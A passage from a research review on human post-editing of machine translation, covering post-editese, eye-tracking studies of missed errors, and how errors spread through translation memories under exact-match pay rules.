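The subtitles provide better evidence of priming, because statistical and neural systems both translated the same sentences. In German, vocabulary variety was 4.2% lower than in human translation when post-editors worked from neural drafts and 3.5% lower when they worked from statistical ones. In French, the figures were 1.9% and 0.7%. Texts edited from neural drafts had less varied vocabulary than those edited from statistical drafts, but their word-class sequences were closer to normal German and French.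 The raw outputs differed in the same two ways. Difficult source sentences can't explain these differences, but the instruction to edit lightly could still explain at least part of them.

### Why some researchers found no post-editese

Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), whose work Toral summarises, showed translation students and colleagues a mixture of human and post-edited translations of news from English into Dutch. Neither the readers nor a program that used 55 features of vocabulary, grammar and meaning could distinguish the two kinds.

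This conflicts less with Toral's results than it may seem to, because a difference in averages can be real but too small to show whether any one text was post-edited. If a human translation of 10,000 words contains 2,000 different words, a post-edited version with 3.9% less varied vocabulary, as in the German subtitles, would contain about 1,920. Readers would hardly notice 80 fewer different words in a text of that length. Variation in style between translators can also easily hide a difference of this size.

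Another objection is that researchers mostly compared texts they had commissioned for the purpose. Volkart and Bouillon therefore ran a pilot study on real translation jobs from English into French, in *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (2022). In *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity* (2024), they analysed three sets of professional translations into French, from English and German. They measured how varied the translations of each source word were, from no variety for a word always translated the same way to a lot for a word with several equally common translations.

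Post-edited texts had less variety of this kind than human translations, and their sentences more often followed the structure of the source. But the post-editors had made the raw output more varied, which is why Volkart and Bouillon call them gatekeepers. These results make it hard to dismiss post-editese as a product of artificial experiments. In real jobs, however, some of the differences may come from the source texts. If a company sends its routine texts to machine translation and its advertising to human translators, the source texts will already differ in style.

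Results from students are also mixed. Schumacher (2025) compared English-to-French translations that students wrote from scratch with ones they post-edited from neural drafts. Lexical density and average sentence length did not differ significantly, but the post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and a structure closer to the source. Whether researchers find post-editese therefore depends partly on what they measure, and vocabulary variety has been a more consistent sign of it than lexical density.

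### Two GPT-5 drafts of the same editorial

LLMs can produce drafts in different styles on request, so researchers can more easily vary the draft while keeping the source the same. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate 18 British newspaper editorials into French twice. They asked only for a translation to get the literal drafts, and for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French and no constructions copied from English to get the idiomatic ones. Twelve master's students in translation then post-edited a 594-word editorial about the future of the European Union. Six were randomly assigned the literal draft and six the idiomatic one.

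The idiomatic draft's vocabulary was 5.6% more varied than the literal draft's, and the difference was still 5.5% after post-editing, even though the students had 110 minutes for a fairly short text and were told to edit it fully. Differences in sentence structure shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students rewrote sentences that sounded too English, which both drafts contained, until French grammar left little more to change.

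Because everyone had the same text and nobody had told the students to keep their changes to a minimum, this result is stronger evidence of priming in vocabulary than Toral's comparisons, even though it comes from only 12 people.

Scourneau and De Faria Pires also examined what happened to the errors. Two experienced translators agreed on a list of errors in each draft, then separately judged every student's edits. The averages below combine their judgements:

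| | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Left unchanged | 15.25 | 17 |
| Changed, but still wrong | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| Corrected | 9.5 | 3.75 |
| Miss rate | 69% | 84% |

The idiomatic draft had fewer errors, but the students left more of them untouched. Including errors they changed but did not correct, about 20 of the original errors remained in the texts from the idiomatic draft and 21.5 in those from the literal one. The client therefore gained almost no accuracy from the better-written draft. Yamada's students, however, left far fewer major errors when they had the better draft.

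In the source, a genocidal war "has horrified European populations". The literal draft kept "European", but the idiomatic draft replaced "European populations" with "les opinions publiques" (public opinion), and three of the six students did not restore the missing word. Scourneau and De Faria Pires think the natural phrase may have made the omission less noticeable. The error is mild because the idiomatic draft used "européenne" earlier in the same sentence, so readers could probably guess whose opinion it meant.

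They also suggest that the rearranged sentences took more effort to compare with the English. A post-editor can match a literal draft to the source almost word by word, so a missing word is obvious. An idiomatic draft has many words without a direct counterpart, so an omission can look like another free translation. But the students may also have been less watchful because they trusted the better French too much or got bored with less to rewrite. The results can't settle the question because, as in the earlier experiments, the errors differed along with the text around them. The annotators also considered some of the errors in the idiomatic draft more serious.

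Individual results overlapped considerably between the two groups. Students with the literal draft left 29% to 77% of its errors unchanged, compared with 58% to 85% for the idiomatic draft, averaged across the two annotators. With six people in each group, one or two unusually careful students could explain much of the gap. None of the students had much training in post-editing, and professionals might do better with either draft.

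### Traces of style and missed errors

The students who started from the literal draft produced less varied texts than the other group. By that measure their work had more post-editese, yet they corrected twice the share of errors. The other group's richer vocabulary came from GPT-5 and did not reflect how carefully the students had checked the text.

Other research also suggests that post-edited translations can differ in style from human translations without being less accurate. Toral describes a study in which Farrell (2018) found that some expressions were significantly more common in post-edited Italian texts than in human translations, although the two kinds of text had a comparable number of errors. Toral also describes an earlier experiment by Fiederer and O'Brien (2009), in which participants rated post-edited German translations of a software manual higher for accuracy and human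 translations higher for style.

In *Source or Target First*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues (2022) had twenty translation students post-edit one part of a news article with the source sentence displayed first and the other part with the machine translation displayed first. The students made more optional changes to wording that was already correct when they saw the source first (5.1 per hundred words, compared with 4.3), but they corrected about half of the errors either way. Seeing the source first may have reduced how much the machine translation primed their choice of words, as Volkart and colleagues had expected, but it did not noticeably help them find errors.

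Post-editese is therefore good evidence that features of a draft survive post-editing, but poor evidence that errors do. A post-editor who compares every sentence with the source and finds nothing wrong will leave the machine's style intact. In technical texts, less varied wording can be an advantage, because readers need the same part of a device to have the same name throughout. An error can also survive when the style does not. Suppose the source says that a drug did not relieve the symptoms, and the draft reads "The drug relieved the symptoms". A post-editor who changes this to "The medication eased the patients' complaints" has replaced nearly all of the machine's wording but still left out the "not".

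## What eye-tracking and keystroke records show about post-editors' attention

When a post-editor leaves an error in place, the finished translation doesn't show why. They may never have read the word, or they may have compared it with the source and decided it was right. Eye trackers, which record where on the screen someone is looking, can help separate these cases, especially when combined with keystroke records. Experiments of this kind have found that translators look longer at errors they go on to correct, starting with the first glance, but they provide much less information about the errors translators miss.

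### What the recordings measure

A reader's eyes stop on one spot for roughly a quarter of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next. In an invented recording, a post-editor checks "The drug relieved the symptoms" against "Das Medikament hat die Symptome nicht gelindert" ("The drug did not relieve the symptoms"). Her fixations, in milliseconds, fall on "relieved" (220), "relieved" again (180), "drug" (200), "relieved" (150), "symptoms" (210), "gelindert" (250), "nicht" (400) and "relieved" (300). Then she starts typing the correction. The table gives the usual measures for "relieved", ignoring the time the eyes spend jumping:

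| Measure | What it adds up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | The first stop on the word | 220 ms |
| First pass | All stops before the eyes leave the word | 400 ms |
| Regression path | Everything from first contact until the eyes move on to the right, including looks back | 750 ms |
| Total target reading time | All stops on the word in the whole session | 850 ms |
| Total source reading time | All stops on the matching source words | 650 ms |
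| Eye-key span | Time from first contact to the first keystroke of the correction | 1,910 ms |

The source reading time includes "nicht", although nothing in the draft corresponds to it. A program that counted only "gelindert" as the match for "relieved" would report 250 ms and leave out the fixation on "nicht" that exposed the error. Omissions are generally awkward to study with eye tracking because the draft contains no wrong word to look at.

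Keystroke records add the pauses between bursts of typing. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort*, use two ratios:

**pause ratio = total time in pauses ÷ total editing time**

**average pause ratio = average length of a pause ÷ average time per word**

If the post-editor spends 14 seconds on the seven-word German sentence, or 2 seconds per word, and pauses for 10 of those seconds, her pause ratio is 71%, whether she stops twice or ten times. Her average pause ratio, which is the average pause length divided by the average time per word, is 2.5 with two 5-second pauses but only 0.5 with ten 1-second pauses. Some researchers treat many short pauses as a sign of effort, and therefore interpret a low average pause ratio the same way. How long a gap must last to count as a pause is still a research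 question, which *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research* (2026) examines.

Gaze is informative only if people think about what they look at. Rojo López, Vicente López and Tangsgaard Hvelplund (2024), in *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing*, trace this "eye-mind assumption" to a 1980 paper by Just and Carpenter.

### Commission translators and sentences with one error

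*Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which translators at the European Commission's translation service post-edited single sentences that the Commission's own neural system had translated from English into German. Each sentence had two versions, one with an error and one with the correct word in its place, and each translator saw only one version. The researchers had found the errors by comparing raw output with the service's post-edited versions. They asked the translators for publishable quality but did not let them consult dictionaries or other resources.

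| Type of error | Example | Errors left | Correct words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated term | Breaks in the working day became "Brüche" (fractures) | 81 of 311 (26%) | 38 of 311 (12%) |
| Function word | "zum Vorschlag" for "on the proposal", instead of "auf Vorschlag" | 160 of 283 (57%) | 47 of 282 (17%) |
| Register (level of formality) | "Umsetzung" for "implementation", instead of "Durchführung" | 497 of 606 (82%) | 111 of 604 (18%) |
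| Total | | 738 of 1,200 (62%) | 196 of 1,197 (16%) |

The professional translators missed 62% of the errors, or 41% if register errors are excluded. Register errors account for two thirds of the misses, and many of them may not be errors at all. The translators changed the supposedly wrong word in 18.0% of cases and the supposedly right one in 18.4%, so they evidently saw no difference between them. "Umsetzung" and "Durchführung", for example, both mean implementation, and a preference for one may be a house rule or one post-editor's taste.

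The translators did recognise the other two types as errors, because they changed incorrect words far more often than correct ones. They still left a quarter of the mistranslated terms unchanged. The example in the table, a working day with fractures in it, makes no sense even to someone who has never seen the English. A ban on looking things up may explain some of the missed specialist terms, but it hardly explains this kind of error.

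The experiment most likely had 30 participants, although the paper's table lists only 27 (18 women and 9 men). *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra, 2019), a conference abstract about the same experiment, reports 30 translators and 100 sentences. *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT* (Schaeffer, 2022) also reports 30, but with 81 sentences. Thirty people reading 81 sentences would produce 2,430 observations, close to the 2,397 in the paper, whereas 27 people would produce only 2,187. Perhaps three participants did not fill in the questionnaire about their background.

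Vardaro and colleagues compared how the translators read errors they corrected with how they read correct words they left alone. The corrected errors took longer on every measure, from the first fixation to the total reading time on both the draft and the source. Making the correction adds to the total reading time, because people look at a word while replacing it. The first fixation is better evidence that they noticed something, since it ends before typing starts.

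The translators also looked at the source longer when a term was mistranslated than when a function word was wrong. This makes sense, because "zum Vorschlag" is bad German regardless of the English, while choosing the right term usually depends on the source. First fixations did not differ between error types.

These published comparisons leave out the 738 errors that the translators did not correct. If first fixations on those errors were also longer than on correct words, the translators may have sensed a problem but left it uncorrected. If the fixations were no longer than usual, the translators probably didn't notice anything odd. The recordings could help show which happened.

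### The same sentences in front of students

Schaeffer later gave the same sentences to 30 translation students at the University of Mainz and compared the students with the Commission's translators. The students' average age was 22 and the professionals' was 46. Schaeffer used a questionnaire about training, language use and experience to place everyone on a continuous scale of competence.

First fixations on errors differed from those on correct words, and competence did not significantly affect this difference. Among people with high competence scores, a short first fixation on an error tended to precede a quick correction, and a long one a slow correction. Among people with low scores, the pattern was reversed. Schaeffer treats a long first fixation as a strong signal that something is wrong. On this reading, the more competent translators stopped to think when the signal was strong,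 while the less competent ones acted on a strong signal at once and hesitated over a weak one.

Long or unfamiliar words can also cause long first fixations, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern. The groups also differed in more than training, as 47% of the students had started learning their second language before the age of seven, compared with 12% of the professionals. Schaeffer reasonably assumes that anyone who corrected an error had recognised it, but he does not report how many errors each group corrected. The study therefore suggests that students notice the errors they correct as early as professionals do, but it does not show whether they notice as many.

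### Which errors take the most effort

Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues studied which translation errors take a lot of typing to correct, which take a lot of thought, and which take both. Thirteen professionals and ten master's students post-edited newspaper passages that Google's 2014 system had translated from English into Dutch. Two of the researchers had already marked the errors and given each a weight from 0 to 4. Of the 63 sentences, 60 had at least one error, so these were poor drafts by current standards.

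Post-editors took longer on sentences with worse errors, fixated on them more often, typed in more bursts and made larger changes. The average length of a fixation and the share of time spent pausing did not increase. Grammatical errors, such as wrong word order, mainly affected the typing measures. Passages that did not make sense, or that differed in meaning from the source, mainly affected the number of fixations and the time taken.

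Errors of meaning therefore add more to post-editors' reading time than to their typing. A company that estimates effort from the number of changed words will underestimate the work of checking meaning, and may set rates or deadlines that discourage it. But the study measured effort for whole sentences, and an error that nobody notices adds no effort. If post-editors had missed half of the shifts in meaning, the average effort measured for that type of error would have been lower.

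Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by Broekkamp and van den Bergh, in which students revising texts full of grammatical errors concentrated on the grammar and ignored larger problems. If post-editors do the same, a cleaner draft should leave them more attention for meaning, which would work against any tendency to relax when the draft is good.

Some of the extra reading time may be due to the source text rather than the error. Carl and Toledo Báez (2019), in *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, had 16 Chinese translation students and eight professional Spanish translators mark errors in machine translations of the same six short English texts. For each word, they calculated the share of annotators who had marked an error. In the headline "Killer nurse receives four life sentences", the Chinese machine translation translated "sentences" with the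 word for grammatical sentences. All 16 students marked this word as an error, 15 of them as an accuracy error, so its accuracy-error score was 0.94.

Carl and Toledo Báez then compared these scores with eye-tracking and keystroke records from people who had translated or post-edited the same texts. The more annotators agreed on an accuracy error, the longer post-editors spent reading and typing. But source words whose machine translation had such errors were also harder for people translating from scratch. People translating into very different languages also spent longer reading English words that had accuracy errors in the Spanish draft. Fluency errors showed no such link.

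Long reading times near an accuracy error can mean that the English was difficult for both people and the machine. Vardaro and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the same sentence with and without the error. The scores are also of limited use for studying errors that are easy to miss. One Chinese annotator marked 28 errors and another marked 144 in the same texts, so a low score can mean either that most people overlooked a subtle error or that the word was never wrong.

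### Reading better drafts

One question about post-editors' watchfulness is whether they read good drafts less closely. Rojo López and colleagues recruited 25 professionals and 27 students to post-edit a machine translation of a 191-word *Guardian* article from English into Spanish. One group received a neural draft from DeepL and the other a statistical draft from PROMT, and no participant knew which kind of system had produced their draft. After discarding poor recordings, the researchers had 18 professionals and 20 students left.

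Rojo López and colleagues found no significant difference in time or fixation duration, either between the two systems or between professionals and students. Fixations were shorter with the neural draft in both groups, but not significantly. They cite an earlier English-to-Greek study by Stasimioti and Sosoni that also found shorter fixations with the neural draft, again without a significant difference. Shorter fixations could mean that people checked the neural draft less carefully or that it was easier to read. Fixation duration may also be a poor way to detect less careful checking, since Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues found that worse drafts attracted more fixations but not longer ones.

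A recent experiment with drafts from an LLM offers a better clue about why fluent errors are easy to pass over. For *Reading to Translate or Translating to Read?*, Zhang, Yao and Li (2026) recorded 26 Chinese student translators as they translated and post-edited short texts between English and Chinese. GPT-4o had produced the drafts for post-editing. The researchers then tested which of two quantities better explained how long the students looked at each word of the translation. Both are forms of surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so an unexpected word has a high value:

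**monolingual surprisal = −log p(word | earlier words of the translation)**

**translation surprisal = −log p(word | source sentence and earlier words of the translation)**

In the trial sentence, a language model given only "The drug" might give "relieved" a probability of 1 in 8, which is a surprisal of 3 bits. A translation system that is also given the German would give "did" a high probability and might give "relieved" a probability of only 1 in 1,024, a surprisal of 10 bits. These invented probabilities show how a fluent mistranslation can be predictable English even when it is a very unlikely translation of the source.

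Monolingual surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its own language, best explained how long the students looked at words in the translation. If that also holds for mistranslations, "relieved" would get no more attention than any other ordinary word in the sentence, while an ungrammatical or absurd word would slow the reader down. Zhang and colleagues modelled words in general rather than errors, and combined translation with post-editing in much of the analysis. They did not test whether the students missed more of the predictable errors, so this is only a plausible explanation.

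### How attention divides between source and draft

*Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* (Moorkens, 2018) reviews studies of where post-editors look. In one by Carl and colleagues, fixations and viewing time were concentrated on the draft. Nitzke and Oster found that people looked at the target text in similar ways whether translating or post-editing, but gave the source far less attention when post-editing. The drop was largest for specialised texts, where a wrong term can do the most harm.

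Post-editing also seems to be tiring because editors have to compare the translation with the source. Moorkens reports that Krings, who pioneered research on post-editing effort, found that post-editing took less mental effort than translating from scratch only when the post-editors could not see the source.

None of these studies tested whether people who neglect the source miss more accuracy errors. Vardaro and colleagues found that translators spent longer reading the source for errors they corrected. Reading the source may have exposed those errors, or the translators may have already noticed something odd in the German and checked the English to find out what it should say. Seeing the source first did not noticeably help Volkart and colleagues' students find errors, which is a reason for caution about reading order as a remedy.

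The overall percentage of time a post-editor spends on the source is also too crude to show whether they read the words behind an error. One post-editor could spend 40% of the time on the source and still skip "nicht" ("not"), while another could spend 15% and check every negation and number. A better test would measure how long each person looked at the source words behind an error before making any change or moving to the next segment, then compare people who corrected the error with people who left it. Researchers would also have to vary how much people read the source to find out whether reading it helps them correct errors, because people who already suspect an error will look there anyway.

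### Errors never looked at and errors accepted

Suppose three post-editors leave "The drug relieved the symptoms" unchanged. The first never looks at the German. The second looks at "nicht" ("not") for 200 milliseconds but is already thinking about the next sentence. The third reads both versions twice and accepts the draft because she thinks "gelindert" means "made worse". All three miss the same error, but they need different help. The first needs a workflow that makes her look at the source, the second needs a reason to compare the two sentences piece by piece, and the third needs better German or a colleague to check her work.

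None of the experiments above reports how many missed errors fall into each group. Even with the recordings, the division would depend on technical choices. Rojo López and colleagues discarded fixations shorter than 150 milliseconds, and other studies they cite used limits from 100 to 200. Some laboratories would therefore count a 120-millisecond glance at "nicht" as reading, while others would discard it. Zhang and colleagues excluded words with less than 20 milliseconds of total reading time, and even this low limit left about one word in ten without a usable value. Readers may not have paid attention to some of those words, but they can also read short words without looking directly at them, and trackers lose data.

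The equipment also has limited precision. The tracker Rojo López and colleagues used was accurate to half a degree, which is about half a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. A line of ordinary 12-point text is about that high, so the software can mistakenly assign a fixation to the line above or below. Laboratories often use large type and double spacing for this reason.

A fixation on the right word doesn't prove that the person understood it or compared it with anything. A long fixation could mean doubt, difficulty, or distraction. Researchers can ask people to think aloud, but this changes how they work. According to Moorkens, Krings found that people worked about 30% faster when they did not have to talk. Replaying the recording afterwards and asking about each missed error would disrupt the work less, although people may invent a reason for a decision they never made.

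### Laboratory sessions and paid work

Most of these texts were shorter than 200 words, which keeps participants fresh and the data manageable. But nobody had to review a long, mostly correct document, so none of these experiments could detect whether attention declines over a long run of correct sentences. The Commission's translators, for instance, saw an error in about half of their sentences.

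People in a laboratory also know that their eyes are being recorded, which may make them more thorough than usual, and they usually have no deadline. The Commission's translators had a recommended time of seven to nine minutes per text but did not have to keep to it. But they worked on isolated sentences without their usual terminology resources, so they probably missed some errors they would otherwise have corrected. Their miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than in their daily work.

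Rojo López and colleagues came closer to normal conditions by using Trados Studio, a commercial translation program, and allowing internet searches. But participants sat in fixed chairs in a room with the blinds down, and even with these controls, more than a quarter of the recordings were unusable. Moorkens asked participants in his own study not to answer their phones, but two of the four experienced post-editors did.

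## What happened when translators stopped checking exact translation-memory matches

Translation software stores earlier human translations in a translation memory and offers them again when the same or a similar sentence turns up. Long before neural MT, translation companies discouraged translators from checking exact matches, where the new sentence was identical to a stored one. Companies often paid little or nothing for checking these matches, and some locked them so that translators couldn't change them. None of the studies below compared a company's translations before and after such a rule, but they suggest that translators miss many wrong matches even when they are free to correct them.

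### Exact, in-context and partial matches

When a translator confirms a segment, the software stores the source and the translation as a pair. It then compares every new segment with the stored sources. Suppose the memory contains "Das Medikament hat die Symptome nicht gelindert" with the correct translation, "The drug did not relieve the symptoms":

| Match | What the new text contains | What the translator should have to do |
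|---|---|---|
| Exact (100%) | The same German sentence | Nothing |
| In-context | The same sentence, with the same neighbouring sentences as before | Nothing |
| Partial ("fuzzy") | "Das Medikament hat die Schmerzen nicht gelindert" | Change "symptoms" to "pain" |

In the partial match, six of the seven German words are the same, which is 86% by a simple count. Commercial programs calculate the percentage with their own formulas, and they usually highlight the words that differ.

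Translation-memory match scores compare one source sentence with another. They don't measure whether the stored translation is right. If an earlier translator left out the "not" in "The drug did not relieve the symptoms", the software will offer "The drug relieved the symptoms" as a 100% match the next time that source sentence appears.

A correct translation can also become wrong when it is reused in a new context. "Sie wurde am Freitag entlassen" means "She was discharged on Friday" in a patient's file, but "She was dismissed on Friday" in a nurse's personnel file. Translations can also become outdated, for instance when a company renames a product. Moorkens (2011) cites an early warning by the translation scholar Lynne Bowker that stored translations can "become inaccurate over time".

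### Lower pay for exact matches

Slator's *Editing Translation Memory Matches in the Localization Industry*, a news item from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, reports that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau paid suppliers 25% of the normal word rate for exact matches. A group of translation companies had sued the Bureau, claiming that they lost time and money because it forced them to use a "flawed and polluted" memory that nobody had properly revised.

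A translator who normally translates 10 words a minute has to get through 40 words a minute to earn the same at a quarter of the rate. That leaves 1.5 seconds per word to read the source, read the translation and correct any errors. Even the revisers who barely changed raw machine output in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment spent more than twice as long on each word. Checking is unpaid when the rate is zero, and translators can't correct errors they notice in locked segments.

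Many translators evidently checked exact matches anyway. When Slator asked its readers how often they still had to change exact matches, 53% answered "often" or "very often" and 14% answered "rarely". But the poll did not separate errors from matters of taste, and people annoyed by bad matches may have been more likely to vote.

### Three Canadian workplaces

Matthieu LeBlanc, a translation researcher, spent more than 300 hours over about three months at three Canadian translation companies and departments, which each had 22 to 80 employees and translated almost exclusively from English into French. He watched translators at their desks in 21 sessions and held 52 interviews, mostly with translators and revisers (LeBlanc, 2016, *La traduction spécialisée à l'ère des nouvelles technologies*).

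The translators valued the memory for repetitive texts, according to LeBlanc's summary of his earlier article, *Translators on translation memory (TM)* (2013). They complained mainly about management. Employers had begun to factor reusable text into productivity calculations, had raised individual targets and had required translators to recycle stored translations. LeBlanc later concluded that these changes in business practice had unsettled translators more than the design of the software had. Satisfaction had declined at the two workplaces that enforced the reuse of exact matches without revision.

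Translators also told LeBlanc that they no longer had time to read up on a subject, so the memory had become their main reference and sometimes their only one. One pointed out that they didn't know who had translated a stored segment, or whether that person knew the field. A translator who doubts a term then has little to check it against, because looking it up in the memory returns the same wording.

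Most interviewees believed that quality had suffered. They may be right, but LeBlanc collected their opinions and did not count errors. Higher targets and compulsory reuse also began at the same time, so the interviews can't show how much harm either would have done alone.

### Experiments with errors planted in the memory

In the pilot study *Productivity vs Quality?* (2005), Bowker gave three groups of translation students the same short text and 40 minutes to translate it. One group had no translation memory, another had a good one, and the third had one in which Bowker had planted errors without telling them. Both groups with a memory worked faster than the group without, but the third group's translations contained many of the planted errors. Bowker concluded that translators may be too uncritical of what a memory offers, especially under time pressure.

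Carlota Ribas López (2007) tried something similar with professionals. She planted three types of error in a translation memory and hired four translators, each with more than three years' experience, through the freelancing site ProZ. She told them that she would reuse the memory for future work. None of them found all the errors, and the memory they sent back still contained many of them. Only one translator reported that the memory contained errors. The type of error did not appear to affect whether they corrected it, though four people are too few to settle that.

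Ford (2016), in *Can you trust a TM?*, repeated Bowker's third condition with more people. The text was 14 sentences about Microsoft Office, and Ford built the memories from Microsoft's translations into 14 languages. To create a false exact match, she changed the stored English and left its translation alone. For example, she changed one stored sentence to say that programs "are automatically updated", but its translation still said that they are not.

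Ford analysed 60 translations by master's students and 15 by professionals, who worked in pairs from English into Arabic:

| Type of sentence | Number | Right response | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exact match | 4 | Leave it | 72% | 97% |
| False exact match | 5 | Correct it | 60% | 40% |
| Partial match | 3 | Edit it | 53% | 76% |

Students missed 40% of the false exact matches and professionals missed 60%, although neither group had a deadline or instructions to leave these segments alone.

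The professionals' figure probably overstates what happens in paid work. The exercise was part of a training course, and they had learned to use the software only the day before. Some told Ford that quality didn't matter because she would delete the files anyway. Three of the 15 pairs didn't translate the two sentences for which the memory had no match. Others said they had seen the errors in the exact matches but hadn't changed them, which may have been an excuse.

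The professionals edited most of the partial matches, where the software showed what had changed, and left most of the exact ones, right or wrong. This would make sense if they took "100%" to mean that a sentence needed no work. But the students did slightly worse on partial matches than on false exact ones, even though the software showed them the changes too. The sentences in each row also differed, so some errors may have been harder to spot. Ford would have needed to show another group the same wrong translations without the "100%" label to isolate its effect.

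### Memory matches compared with machine translation

For *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs from translation memories*, Guerberof Arenas had eight professionals translate 791 words of software help text from English into Spanish. About a third of the text came with an 80–90% match from a translation memory, a third came with a statistical machine translation, and the rest had no suggestion. The translators did not know where any suggestion came from.

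| | New text | Machine translation | Memory matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections needed per translator | – | 27 | 22 |
| Errors in the finished texts (all eight) | 27 | 34 | 65 |
| Accuracy errors among them | 9 | 14 | 34 |
| Median speed (words per minute) | 9.7 | 11.2 | 10.6 |

All eight translators left more errors in the memory segments than in either of the other types. Across the group, the memory segments needed 176 corrections and the machine-translated segments needed 216. If every remaining error came from the draft, translators missed 37% of the needed corrections in the memory segments and 16% in the machine-translated ones. The true rates are probably lower, because translators also introduce errors.

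Guerberof Arenas suggests that translators check a sentence less closely when it reads like human writing, while the faults of machine output are easy to see. The memory matches in her experiment were fluent but differed slightly in meaning from the source, so they resembled today's neural drafts more than the machine translations did.

However, the two types of segment also needed different corrections. Of the 22 corrections needed in the memory segments, 17 were places where the new English differed from the old, which translators could find only by reading the English. In the machine translation, 25 of the 27 errors were language errors, such as wrong word order, that are visible in the Spanish alone. The translators may have been equally careful with both types and found one kind of error harder to find, as Yamada's students may have done with neural drafts.

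Guerberof Arenas did not find the gap in a larger project either, where machine translation and memory matches of 85–94% did not differ significantly in quality. Errors were hard to count in that project too. *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer* reports that the three reviewers who checked the work of the project's 24 translators agreed less than Guerberof Arenas had expected. In the pilot, she had classified all the errors herself.

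### How one wrong translation spreads

If a post-editor overlooks the missing "not" in the trial report and confirms "The drug relieved the symptoms", the software stores that translation with the German sentence. When next year's report repeats the sentence, the software inserts the stored translation as an exact match, and the next translator is paid a quarter of the usual rate to confirm it. Depending on the program, the entry may now carry a new date and another translator's name, which would make it look newly approved even though nobody has compared it with the German.

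Partial matches can turn one wrong entry into several. If a later report says that the drug did not relieve the pain, the program highlights the changed noun. A translator who changes only the highlighted word will write "The drug relieved the pain", and the memory will then contain two wrong pairs that have to be corrected separately.

How far the original error travels depends on whether translators' corrections reach the memory. Assume that ten successive reports contain the sentence, that the first goes out with the error, and that each later translator has a 60% chance of missing it, like Ford's professionals:

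| What happens to exact matches | Wrong reports, on average | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks them | 10 | 1 + 9 |
| Translators correct only the report | 6.4 | 1 + 9 × 0.6 |
| Translators correct the report and the memory | 2.5 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁹ |

Even poor checking prevents most of the damage if the corrections go back into the memory.

Reuse does not necessarily produce more errors overall, though. If translators drop the "not" once in a hundred times, ten separate translations of the sentence will contain 0.1 errors on average. Ten unchecked copies of one translation will also average 0.1 errors, but either all ten will be right (a 99% chance) or all ten will be wrong (1%). A company that spot-checks one report will therefore usually find nothing, and a client who finds the error in one report may find it in all the others.

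### Context matching, maintenance and paid review

In-context matching addresses the problem of the discharged patient and the dismissed nurse by also comparing the neighbouring sentences. If they differ, the software offers only an ordinary exact match, which the company can send to a translator. Idiom WorldServer called its version "In-Context Exact", and SDL Trados called its version "PerfectMatch".

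Matching the surrounding context does not catch a translation that was wrong from the start. If next year's trial report repeats a whole paragraph, the sentence with the missing "not" becomes an in-context match. Companies are most inclined to lock this type of match, so the error becomes less likely to be corrected.

Maintaining the memory is the obvious remedy for faulty entries. Bowker recommended a smaller memory of well-chosen texts, which offers fewer but better suggestions. Rieche (2004) recommended revising the memory after every project, deleting duplicate entries and, where many people contribute, making a specialised team responsible for it. Software can help by searching for identical source sentences with different translations. This would expose the missing "not" if the memory also contained a correct version, but not if every copy had the same error.

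Companies can also pay translators to review exact matches, either by the hour or at a rate that covers the time needed to compare them with the source. All of Ribas López's participants thought translators should be paid something for every match, although two of the four professionals accepted a lower rate for exact ones. None of the experiments varied pay, so we don't know how many more errors translators would catch if they were paid more to check. Ford's students missed 40% of the errors even though they had no financial reason to hurry, which suggests that better pay alone won't solve the problem.

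### Machine translations with high confidence scores

A company could apply the same rule to machine translation and skip reviewing segments that quality-estimation software scores highly. Much of the experience with exact matches would then be relevant. Low pay for checking a segment, or locking it, leaves errors in place whether a person or a machine wrote them, and a translator who sees "98%" may be as reluctant to change the segment as one who sees "100%".

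An exact match shows that two source sentences are identical, and the company infers that the old translation will do. A quality score, however, directly estimates whether the new translation is good. It could therefore flag a faulty sentence that a translation memory would offer as a 100% match, but it could also be wrong about a sentence that nobody has read.

That last difference makes skipping review riskier for fresh machine output. Someone wrote or corrected the stored translation with the source at hand, and a reviser and a client may have read it too, but nobody has read an unreviewed machine translation. Machine translation errors are also harder to fix permanently, because correcting one doesn't stop the system from making a similar error in the next sentence, while correcting a memory entry fixes every later exact match.

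Once a post-editor confirms a machine translation, it enters the translation memory alongside sentences that people wrote from scratch, and translators can't tell the two apart unless the company records where each came from. If the post-editor overlooked a missing "not", the next translator who gets the same source sentence receives the machine's error as a 100% match.

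## Choosing how to read a machine translation against its source

A post-editor has to decide which text to read first, how often to look at the other one, and whether to go through the job again at the end. Volkart and colleagues cite a survey of post-editing teachers in which half gave no clear advice on reading order, a third told students to start with the source, and a fifth told them to start with the translation. Most experiments on these choices used human translations, so their results may not hold for machine translation. The best-supported advice is to compare every sentence with the source.

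### Reading the translation alone

Someone who reads only the translation can't detect a mistake that leaves a plausible English sentence. "Das Medikament hat die Symptome nicht gelindert" means "The drug did not relieve the symptoms". If the machine drops "nicht" ("not"), the draft reads "The drug relieved the symptoms", which is also the correct translation of the German sentence without "nicht". However carefully they read that sentence, they can't tell which German sentence it came from. Omitted details cause the same problem. "The study included 214 adults" is a complete sentence, whether or not the German added that they all had diabetes. Only a contradiction elsewhere in the report, or knowledge of the trial, could make the reader suspicious.

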